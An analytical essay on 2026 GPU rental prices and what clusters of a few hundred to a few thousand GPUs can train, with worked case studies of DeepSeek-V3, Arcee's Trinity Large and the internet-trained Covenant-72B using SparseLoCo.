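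The site was expensive to rent. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, gives the rent as $1.25 billion a month. If that covers 220,000 GPUs and nothing else, it comes to about $7.80 per GPU-hour, mostly for Hopper chips. 卜, in *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*, reports that critics said the deal was priced above the market. One possible reason is that Anthropic was short of capacity and few sellers could deliver so many GPUs within weeks. That reason would not apply to someone renting small lots in a glut.

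### GPU rents in 2026

Phillips (2026) noted in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell. On Ornn's index of completed rentals, the B200 cost 48% more in late November than in late August. Over the same three months, Ornn's figure for the price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. A company that rents GPUs to sell tokens therefore had to get far more tokens out of each GPU-hour to keep its margin.

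The November falls came after this rise. The table combines the Ornn figures in SpaceX资讯 with prices from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The peak prices are calculated from Ornn's percentage falls. The B300 is a newer Blackwell model than the B200.

| GPU | Peak on Ornn's index | Ornn, about 24 November | Fall from peak | EconoTimes, 28 November | Change in the week to 28 November |
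|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | about $14.30, mid-October | $10.87 | 24% | $10.85 | −5.7% |
| B200 | about $9.95, 8 November | $9.07 | 8.8% | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| H200 | about $7.80, 11 November | $6.53 | 16% | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| H100 | – | – | – | $2.95 | +2.1% |

By the end of November, only the B300 was still falling on the EconoTimes measure. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, reported that Ornn put the B200 at $8.92 in early December, slightly below its late-November figure but 40% above the $6.38 of three months earlier.

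New US restrictions on Chinese customers may explain part of the dip. Ornn's head of markets told reporters that on-demand rents fell slightly when a ban on remote access to advanced chips took effect, and called the fall a one-off. The head of research at Silicon Data, another index provider, saw no effect on demand. The chief executive of General Compute, a neocloud, estimated that the restrictions might return about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity to the market, but did not expect this to cause a glut. At Colossus 1's ratio of power to GPUs, 1 gigawatt would supply more than 700,000 GPUs.

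Evidence about demand is mixed too. Ramp, which handles spending for tens of thousands of American businesses, found that its customers' spending on tokens rose 42% in July, but only 1.5% over August and September together and 1.65% in October. In the week to 15 November, spending was 12% higher than a month earlier. The chief executive of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, says demand is still growing faster than the industry can build. A head of trading at Goldman Sachs considers oversupply the biggest medium-term risk, ahead of power and permits.

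### Why the indices disagree

SemiAnalysis put the B200 at $6.62 in early December, about a quarter below Ornn's figure. It found a 20% rise over three months, compared with Ornn's 40%. The two firms record different sets of transactions, and GPU-hours are not standardised the way barrels of oil are.

Advertised rental prices can differ from what customers pay. In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gave more weight to large deals, and large customers often get discounts. The median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, so small providers counted about as much as big ones.

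The price of renting a GPU also depends on the terms. A customer who reserves GPUs for a year normally pays less per hour than one who wants them today, and one who lets the provider interrupt the job pays even less. On 1 December, S&P Global began publishing daily prices that separate some of these cases. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) describes 16 of them, covering four NVIDIA models and both on-demand and interruptible service, with some quoted per GPU-hour and others per million output tokens.

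The choice of price index can change a new actor's budget by a third. A job that needs 100,000 B200-hours would cost $892,000 at Ornn's early-December price and $662,000 at SemiAnalysis's. Price changes within one index are more informative than price differences between indexes.

### SpaceX's price cuts and Musk's claim

In late November SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) notes that the new price is close to what Anthropic and Google pay for very large numbers of GPUs. Small customers had been paying extra because GPUs were scarce, and the cut removed most of that premium. The new price is still higher than the B200 price on Ornn's index.

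The same SemiAnalysis report said that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below the market price at the time. Neither company had confirmed this, and Anthropic's reason is unknown. It may have found the H200s too expensive to keep or had newer capacity on the way, since it has agreements for several gigawatts with Amazon, Google and others.

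SpaceX has its own reasons to cut prices early. It rents mostly on short contracts, and in September it planned to add another 660,000 GPUs before the end of 2026, for a total of about 1.44 million, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). With that many GPUs on the way, it would want to rent out its existing ones first. SemiAnalysis did not conclude that the market had peaked. Its model assumes a rent of about $12 for the GB300, NVIDIA's newer Blackwell system, and at that price new Blackwell projects still earn a good return.

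Days later, on 28 November, Musk said that rents were falling for batches of up to about 5,000 GPUs but rising for some tightly connected clusters. He called some of the increases significant and said SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising. If this is right, small buyers could afford fine-tuning and inference in a glut, while the price of large pretraining runs would stay high or rise.

But Musk is a seller, and SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. The average rent it charges could also rise without any customer paying more for the same GPU, if newer and more expensive GPUs made up a growing share of what it rents out. Google's contract, worth $920 million a month, began only in October.

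Independent data could settle the question, but the main indices sort prices by GPU model, not by cluster size or network, and S&P's 16 prices don't separate these either. SemiAnalysis's report supports the first half of Musk's claim, though only for SpaceX's own prices. The second half has no comparable evidence, and the H200 offer fits it poorly. If those 50,000 GPUs form one cluster, SpaceX was offering a cluster ten times Musk's threshold at below the market price. This may be because the age of the chips matters as much as how they are connected.

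Colossus 1 is too unusual to support a general rule that GPUs unsuited to frontier pretraining will become cheap and go to inference. xAI built the site in a hurry with chips from several generations, and SpaceX later tried to join it to two other campuses. Its more than 220,000 GPUs stood in one place, so it was never fragmented compute, and its tenant paid a high price. The evidence of price cuts covers only one landlord and a few weeks, and some market rents recovered within days. The arithmetic of the Llama run is a better reason to expect a premium for large clusters.

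### How cheap a GPU-hour could get

In a bust, the original price of GPUs would stop affecting rents. Owners have already spent that money, so they would rent out a GPU for anything above the cost of its power, hosting and repair. That running cost is therefore a floor under rents, and owners would do better to keep a GPU switched off until rent covered it.

The example below is for one H100. Colossus 1 has a little under 1.4 kilowatts of capacity per GPU, including each GPU's share of the servers and the site. For repairs, *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) uses a failure rate of about 9% a year, based on the GPU and memory faults in Meta's Llama run. The other figures are round assumptions, and actual values vary widely between sites.

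| Cost | Assumption | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.4 kW at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.14 |
| Hosting | $150 per kilowatt per month for space, cooling and basic staff | $0.29 |
| Repair | 9% of GPUs replaced each year at $10,000 each | $0.10 |
| Total | | $0.53 |

Few owners can rent out a GPU every hour of the year. If customers use it 70% of the time, each rented hour has to bring in about $0.76. H100s rented for $2.95 an hour in late November, so rents could fall by almost three-quarters before this owner stopped renting out the GPU. At $0.76 an hour, the 26 million GPU-hours of the Llama 3.1 405B run would cost about $20 million, compared with $77 million at late-November rents, provided that the GPUs were in one cluster.

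The floor differs between owners. An owner who cannot get out of a hosting contract pays for the space anyway, so only power and repair count, and those come to $0.24 an hour before any idle time. An owner short of power, by contrast, may profit from replacing an H100 that still covers its costs, because newer GPUs do more work per kilowatt. If GPUs have to move to a new site, the buyer must also recover the cost of transport, installation and testing from later rent.

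Demand may keep rents well above the floor. In *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper, Ornn argues that open-weight models extend the useful life of older GPUs. It estimates that running such a model on rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the GPUs are always busy. Rent is most of that cost, so lower rents would make tokens cheaper, and some customers of closed models would switch to open ones. Their demand would slow the fall in rents. Ornn sells price data to the GPU market and so has an interest in the market doing well, but the mechanism is plausible.

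### What a failed neocloud would release

Lenders were pulling back from neoclouds before rents fell. In October investors worried about how much debt these companies were taking on, according to The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*. CoreWeave pays about 7% interest on most of its debt, but by early November buyers of its ordinary bonds wanted returns of 15% to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). At those returns, borrowing $1 billion would cost at least $80 million a year more than at 7%. Later that month CoreWeave's bonds reached a record low, and the financing arm of Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it would not lend to AI cloud start-ups that need a lot of capital.

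Smaller neoclouds are more exposed because they have few long contracts with large customers and depend on high short-term rents and older GPUs. Many also borrow against their GPUs, so falling rents reduce both their income and the amount they can borrow. Current rents still leave some margin. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) estimates that it takes about nine months to recover the cost of the chips. NVIDIA has also committed up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers.

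If a neocloud did fail, its lenders would have good reason to keep its clusters whole, because a dismantled cluster earns no rent until someone rebuilds it. For example, McNulty describes a $5 billion loan to xAI from June 2025 that gives the lenders the right, after a default, to take over Colossus 1 and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money.

The plan's main weakness is that staff may leave. McNulty argues that a cluster's value depends on the people who know which racks overheat and which connections are unreliable, and that much of this knowledge is not written down. If these people leave during a bankruptcy, faults accumulate and the cluster becomes less useful for long training runs, which a single bad GPU can stop. It could still handle inference, where a broken server affects only the users it is serving.

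Clusters would break up mainly where the lender cannot keep the building, or where no customer wants so many GPUs at once. Sellers would then naturally sell data-centre H100s and H200s as complete servers, because eight GPUs sit on one board and share fast links. They would sell GB200s as liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs, which few small buyers could install. Loose GPUs of these types don't fit in ordinary computers, so they would be useful mainly as spare parts.

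Renting would reach small customers sooner than a sale of hardware. The owner of a 5,000-GPU cluster can rent it out as 39 lots of 128, but nobody can combine 39 such lots in different cities into one cluster. Some of this supply is already reaching the market without any bankruptcy. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that some AI start-ups had committed to more rented servers than they could use and were quietly looking for others to take them.

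## DeepSeek-V3 and Trinity Large: pretraining on about 2,000 GPUs

Lenders who took over a failed neocloud would probably try to keep its clusters whole, and many of those clusters would have only a few thousand GPUs. Meta used up to 16,384 GPUs to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, but two companies have pretrained large models on 2,048 and published detailed accounts. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so with DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, and Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up with about 30 employees, did so with Trinity Large, released in early 2026. Both models are open-weight, and 2,048 GPUs were enough mainly because both use a mixture-of-experts design.

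### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the Llama total. Meta used only slightly more text, so nearly all of the difference comes from DeepSeek-V3 using fewer weights per token. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on the full cluster. In DeepSeek's tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of 2024. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

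The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China under US export rules. An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has a slower NVLink. DeepSeek puts the H800's NVLink at 160 GB per second, about three times the speed of the network between servers, compared with nine times on an H100.

Slow links are a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models, which need less arithmetic but more communication between GPUs. In each layer, a small router scores the experts for every token. The GPUs then send the token's data to the eight best experts and collect the results. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so much of this traffic had to cross the slower network between servers. Without countermeasures, the GPUs would have spent about as much time communicating as computing.

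DeepSeek reduced network traffic partly by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. One copy of the token's data crosses the network to each of those servers, and NVLink carries it on to the right GPUs. The model represents a token by 7,168 numbers, so at one byte each, each token requires sending at most 29 KB per layer, compared with 57 KB if its eight experts were on eight different servers.

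DeepSeek also overlapped the remaining traffic with computation. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds text into the pipeline from both ends, so a GPU can work on one piece of text while data for another is in transit. The method keeps two copies of the weights in each stage of the pipeline. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units to handle traffic.

They avoided tensor parallelism, which needs faster links between GPUs than other ways of dividing the work. Each GPU therefore had to hold more in memory, so it discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them during the backward pass.

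Finally, DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which is in theory twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic and also reduces memory use and data traffic. Lower precision can make training less accurate. Numbers stored together share a scale, so one unusually large value leaves the others with too little precision. To limit this, DeepSeek gave small blocks of numbers their own scales. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the sums to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

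With these measures, each H800 averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, 35% of its rated 16-bit speed. Meta had reached 41% with better links but without 8-bit arithmetic.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's companion paper, contrasts DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs with rivals' clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands, and argues that designing models and software around the hardware lets smaller teams compete. But those teams need unusually skilled engineers. DeepSeek wrote its own training framework and programmed parts of its communication code in the GPU's low-level instructions.

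A smaller cluster could have done the same job more slowly. The weights, gradient and optimizer averages take 5.4 TB at two bytes per number, so holding them in memory takes at least 68 H800s. But finishing within six months would take about 600 H800s in one cluster, at DeepSeek's speed per GPU.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The total includes 119,000 hours to adapt the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, the fine-tuning and RL that follow pretraining. At the late-November H100 rent of $2.95, the same hours would cost $8.2 million. At $0.76, the break-even rent for the H100 owner in the earlier example, they would cost $2.1 million.

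The reported number of GPU-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours from the model's published size and amount of training data. This shows only that the reported hours are consistent with those published figures.

The $5.6 million is what the final run would cost someone who already had the data, the software and the right settings. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. Because it counts only GPU-hours, it also excludes salaries and the cost of collecting data. It probably excludes the training of the R1 model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to help train V3, since 5,000 GPU-hours would hardly have been enough for that.

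### Trinity Large

Arcee's costs are more useful for a new actor's budget because they include salaries, data and storage as well as GPUs. The company spent $20 million on four models over six months. VentureBeat reports that this was nearly half of all the money Arcee had raised, but wrongly attributes all of it to a single 33-day run on 2,048 B300s, which would be $12.30 per GPU-hour.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and its training. The table compares it with DeepSeek-V3. The operations and speeds are calculated with the 6ND rule, and the percentages are shares of the GPUs' rated 16-bit speed, which is about the same for a B300 as for a B200. The scores are for the versions trained to follow instructions. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

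| | DeepSeek-V3 | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2,048 H800s | 2,048 B300s |
| Weights, in total and per token | 671 billion, 37 billion | 400 billion, 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Pretraining time | 54 days | 33 days |
| Operations per second per GPU | 340 trillion (35%) | 230 trillion (10%) |
| Published cost | $5.6 million for GPU time | $20 million for the whole programme |
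| MMLU-Pro | 75.9% | 75.3% |
| GPQA | 59.1% | 63.3% |

Trinity Large got similar scores to DeepSeek-V3 with 40% of the operations, although the two companies may not have run the tests the same way. But it used its GPUs much less efficiently, probably for several reasons. Very sparse models, which use few of their weights per token, spend more time moving data for each operation. Arcee also gave up 8-bit arithmetic after early problems, and its B300s were so new that they often failed until firmware updates arrived. Its engineers had to try successive test versions of PyTorch, the standard training software, to find one that ran well on the chips.

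Arcee needed a real cluster. NVIDIA reports that InfiniBand connected the GPUs, and Prime Intellect, a company that supplies GPUs and training software, managed them. The design was simpler than DeepSeek's, though. Each copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs, and the heavy traffic between experts stayed inside eight-GPU servers. Arcee credits an optimizer called Muon for allowing batches of up to 134 million tokens, compared with 16 million for Llama 3.1 405B. The run took only about 140,000 steps, so the copies exchanged gradients far fewer times than those in Meta's Llama run, which needed more than a million.

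### The runs that failed

In Trinity Large's first few runs, the prediction error fell as expected at first. Then the router sent more and more tokens to a few experts, until others had almost nothing to learn from, and the model stopped improving. Arcee lowered the learning rate and made two other small adjustments. Each change helped for a while, but the problem came back.

Developers usually prevent this by giving every expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score. After each step, the software raises the bias of experts that got too few tokens and lowers that of experts that got too many. The usual rule, which DeepSeek-V3 also used, changes each bias bᵢ by a fixed amount:

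bᵢ ← bᵢ + γ × sign(n̄ − nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i received, n̄ is the average for all experts, and γ is the size of the change. Because the change is always the same size, the bias can never settle and keeps jumping around its best value. Arcee suspected that this made training unstable, especially with many experts. Its new rule makes the change smaller as the load evens out:

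bᵢ ← bᵢ + λ × tanh(κ × (n̄ − nᵢ) / n̄)

The tanh function is close to zero when its input is small and never exceeds 1, so the bias can settle but cannot make large jumps. Arcee chose the constants λ and κ. The full version also smooths the changes over several steps.

Arcee had tested this rule only briefly and at very small scale. With little cluster time left, it introduced the rule and five other changes at once, including a return to 16-bit arithmetic and three more layers without experts. The next run worked, but Arcee could not afford the experiments that would have shown which changes mattered. A cheaper cluster would have made them easier to afford.

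The shortage of time also affected post-training. Arcee spent most of its cluster time on pretraining and called the first version, Trinity Large Preview, preliminary. It solved only 24% of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. In April 2026 Arcee released Trinity-Large-Thinking, a reasoning version that The Decoder describes as built to compete with Claude Opus on agent tasks. It does well on those tasks but is weaker at general reasoning. devtake's *Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking is a 399B open MoE* says its post-training ran on 1,152 H100s, so this stage did not need the original cluster.

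Trinity Mini, one of Arcee's smaller models, is an example of what can be trained on about 500 GPUs. It has 26 billion weights, uses 3 billion of them per token, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training began on 64 H200s and later moved to 512. It took about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, which 512 H200s could finish in ten days at 40% of their rated speed.

### What 500 to 5,000 GPUs can do in 90 days

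The next table shows how many operations a cluster could deliver in 90 days at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, the same percentage that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes. The rents are EconoTimes' figures for 28 November.

| GPUs | Operations, H100s | Rent, H100s | Operations, B200s | Rent, B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | $3.2 million | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | $10 million |
| 2,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | $13 million | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | $41 million |
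| 5,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | $32 million | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | $103 million |

A cluster of 2,048 H100s would deliver about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, almost twice the total used to train DeepSeek-V3. With 5,000 B200s, a developer could repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run in a little over three months. At these rents, H100s are about 30% cheaper per operation than B200s, so the older chips are the better buy for a developer who can find enough of them in one cluster.

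The 40% figure is optimistic for a very sparse model on new hardware. At the 10% that Arcee reached, 2,000 B200s would deliver only 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. An inexperienced team could easily lose more to poor efficiency than it saved on rent.

These totals are closer to those of leading models than the size of the largest data centres suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper behind the 6ND rule, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

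backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less". According to the same post, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes RL. It therefore covers more than the pretraining totals for DeepSeek-V3 and Trinity Large.

A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 5,000 B200s about eight and a half months. Finishing in 90 days would take about 14,300 B200s or 32,500 H100s, and renting the H100s would cost $207 million at late-November rates, or $53 million at $0.76 an hour. Both GPU counts are still beyond a typical mid-sized cluster. But a site with a million H100s could do about 30 such runs in three months, so training a leading model does not require a site that large.

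The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates the computation behind AI models, suggested that Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He had also expected the Opus 4 models to need about 50,000 H100s' worth of computation, but lowered this to about 25,000 after Kaplan's post. Even the lower estimate is five times the size of the largest H100 cluster in the table.

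Nesov also suggested that Anthropic may have trained some Opus models partly by distillation from a larger model. If so, the smaller model's total may not include the operations used to train the larger one. A new actor without a larger model to distill from would need more operations to reach the same result.

### Data, reinforcement learning and staff

Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms. Anthropic keeps many of its methods secret, so another developer with 10²⁶ operations would probably get a weaker model.

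RL is a large part of the difference. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. The tests did not all use the same settings, but the gap between the two OpenAI models is large. Someone who rented a cluster for 90 days and used it only for pretraining would miss these gains.

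Good training data takes work too. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, assembled 20 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, of which Arcee used 17 trillion. It generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the project, mostly by having models rewrite good web pages in other forms, such as questions and answers.

Generating synthetic text is inference, and DatologyAI's software can run on clusters with several types of GPU. If a model with 8 billion weights generated 8 trillion tokens, it would need 2 × 8 billion × 8 trillion = 1.3 × 10²³ operations, plus those for reading the originals. That is about a tenth of the operations used to train Trinity Large. A new actor could generate the text on scattered, second-hand GPUs before renting a cluster for the main training run.

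Trinity Large involved many people outside Arcee's small staff. Seven of the technical report's named authors worked at Prime Intellect, and the report credits another 30 people at DatologyAI. A new actor could hire similar companies, as Arcee did, but cheaper GPUs would not reduce their fees much.

### The cost of finding out what works

Experiments can cost more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The estimate covers one company in one year, and it combines reports of OpenAI's total spending with Epoch AI's own estimates of what each released model cost to train.

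Epoch AI concludes that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can copy the result for much less. Arcee's work supports this. Arcee used DeepSeek's published design for experts, a batch-size schedule from the Chinese company MiniMax and an optimizer that other researchers had published, and it paid for none of the research behind them. Its failed runs show the limits of copying, because the published rule for balancing experts did not prevent the collapse.

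Newcomers who want to find something new need computing power for experiments, many of which are small enough for fragmented compute. The experiments are separate jobs, so two clusters can each run one and exchange only the results. DeepSeek, for example, tested 8-bit training on two models. The smaller one was similar to DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses 2.4 billion weights per token. Training it on about 1 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did, takes 1.4 × 10²² operations, or a little over three days on 128 H100s. The larger one resembled DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion weights per token, and would take about a month on the same cluster. Adding a 16-bit run for comparison would double the work for each model, but that run could use a cluster in another city.

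Small experiments can be misleading, however. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that many improvements help little or even hurt in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 10% at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. A team limited to small clusters might reject such a design.

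Arcee tested a way of dividing text into longer tokens, which needed about 29% fewer tokens for English, but dropped it because it did not improve the small models in its tests. Nobody knows whether it would have helped Trinity Large. Some problems also appear only in larger models. Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini trained smoothly with the standard balancing rule, but the experts collapsed when Arcee moved to the 400-billion-weight model.

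How much would cheaper experiments help? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If GPU rents fell by three-quarters, a team could run four times as many GPU-hours of experiments on the same budget. With the same researchers, it would progress about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45). The exponents are uncertain, but returns diminish because somebody has to think of the experiments and interpret them.

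A newcomer could still run far fewer experiments than the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, including the cost of serving customers. At that rate, OpenAI would spend an amount equal to Arcee's $20 million in about three and a half hours.

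## Covenant-72B: pretraining over the internet

Covenant-72B, an open-weight model with 72 billion weights, was pretrained on about 20 separate groups of GPUs that exchanged data over the internet, whereas DeepSeek and Arcee each used about 2,000 GPUs in one cluster. The company Covenant AI organised the run and reported on it in March 2026. It is the largest pretraining run over the internet, by amount of computation, known to have finished, so it is the best evidence of what scattered groups of GPUs can do.

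The Llama 3.1 405B run would have taken about 4,500 years if it had exchanged full gradients after every batch at 100 megabits per second. Covenant AI avoided this kind of delay by having the groups exchange data only once every 30 batches and send less than 1% of the usual amount each time.

### From local SGD to SparseLoCo

Write θ for the model's weights, R for the number of replicas, gᵣ for the gradient that replica r computes, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. In standard data-parallel training, every replica makes this update after each batch:

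θ ← θ − η × (1/R) × Σ gᵣ

**Local SGD** relaxes this rule. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights in small steps against the gradient.) Each replica starts from the shared weights θ and takes H steps alone, on its own text. Only then do the replicas average their weights:

θᵣ ← θᵣ − η × gᵣ, repeated H times

θ ← (1/R) × Σ θᵣ

This divides the number of exchanges by H. But the replicas drift apart between exchanges, and their average may be worse than one model trained on all the text.

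The replicas can also send how far they have moved instead of their weights. If Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ is the difference between the shared starting point and where replica r ended up, the averaging step becomes

θ ← θ − (1/R) × Σ Δᵣ

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. Subtracting 0.07 from 1.00 gives the new value, 0.93, which is also the average of 0.90 and 0.96. The formula looks like an ordinary training step with Δᵣ in place of the gradient, so researchers call Δᵣ a pseudo-gradient.

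**DiLoCo**, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes this resemblance literally and gives the average difference, Δ̄, to a second optimizer. Each replica uses AdamW, a standard optimizer, for its local steps. The outer optimizer then uses momentum, a running total of past differences:

m ← μ × m + Δ̄

θ ← θ − α × (Δ̄ + μ × m)

Here μ is the share of the old total that carries over, and α is the outer learning rate. Movements that continue from round to round build up in m, while those that keep reversing cancel out. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo lost only a little quality with up to 500 local steps per exchange.

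DiLoCo makes exchanges rarer but not smaller. For a model with 72 billion weights, one full set of differences at four bytes each is 288 GB, which takes more than six hours to upload at 100 megabits per second.

**SparseLoCo**, from 2025, shrinks the message as well. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how each participant, or peer, used it:

1. The peer copies the shared weights and takes 30 local steps with AdamW.
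2. It computes the difference Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
3. It adds what it left unsent in earlier rounds, eᵣ, shrunk slightly: aᵣ = β × eᵣ + Δᵣ, with β = 0.95.
4. It cuts aᵣ into chunks of 4,096 values and keeps only the 64 largest in each, ignoring signs. This is top-k selection.
5. It rounds each kept value to 2 bits, which allows four possible values, and sends the result, Δ̂ᵣ.
6. It stores everything it did not send, including the rounding error, for the next round: eᵣ ← aᵣ − Δ̂ᵣ. This is error feedback.
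7. It collects the other peers' messages and makes the outer update: θ ← θ − α × (1/R) × Σ Δ̂ᵣ.

Error feedback makes such heavy compression possible. Suppose a weight moves by 0.01 in the same direction every round, too little to reach the top 64. The unsent amount grows to 0.0195 after two rounds and 0.0285 after three, and could reach 0.2, so it is eventually sent. If the weight moves back and forth instead, the unsent amounts mostly cancel. Error feedback accumulates past movements much as momentum does, so SparseLoCo uses it in place of DiLoCo's outer momentum.

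Each value sent needs 2 bits for its size and sign and 12 bits for its position among the 4,096. The 64 values sent from each chunk therefore take 64 × 14 = 896 bits, or 112 bytes, which is 146 times smaller than the 16,384 bytes needed to send all the chunk's values at four bytes each. In theory, 7.36 bits per position would be enough, but Lidin and colleagues found that an encoding close to this limit took too long to compute. The 72 billion weights make about 17.6 million chunks, so each peer sends about 2 GB per round. At 100 megabits per second, the upload takes a little over two and a half minutes.

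### The run

Each peer had at least eight B200 GPUs, typically in one server, and held a complete replica of the model. It trained on batches of 192 texts, each 2,048 tokens long, and took 20 minutes to process 30 batches. An average of 16.9 peers contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20, and at least 70 different peers took part at some point. Together they trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of it web text.

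These settings imply about 5,500 rounds and 80 days of training, with each GPU averaging 530 trillion operations per second during the local steps, or 24% of its rated speed. The total was 6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens = 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds per round, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of the time computing. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's earlier training run over the internet. That run trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s, using DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit messages. Its peers computed for about 38 minutes and then took 8.3 minutes to synchronise, although the model was a seventh the size of Covenant-72B.

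The 70-second exchange time is too short for the line speeds in the same report, which are at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At 110 megabits per second, uploading 2 GB takes 143 seconds. Each peer must also download messages from up to 19 others, about 37 GB in all, which takes 10 minutes at 500 megabits per second. The figures would roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast. At the stated speeds, an exchange could take 12 minutes, and the GPUs would compute for about 62% of the time. That would still be usable, but anyone planning a similar run should budget for lines of several gigabits per second.

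Each peer's download also grows with the number of peers. With 128 peers, it would be 250 GB per round, which takes 33 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. A server that added up the messages first could limit the download to one full set of differences, which is 144 GB at two bytes per value. Rounding the values further could shrink that.

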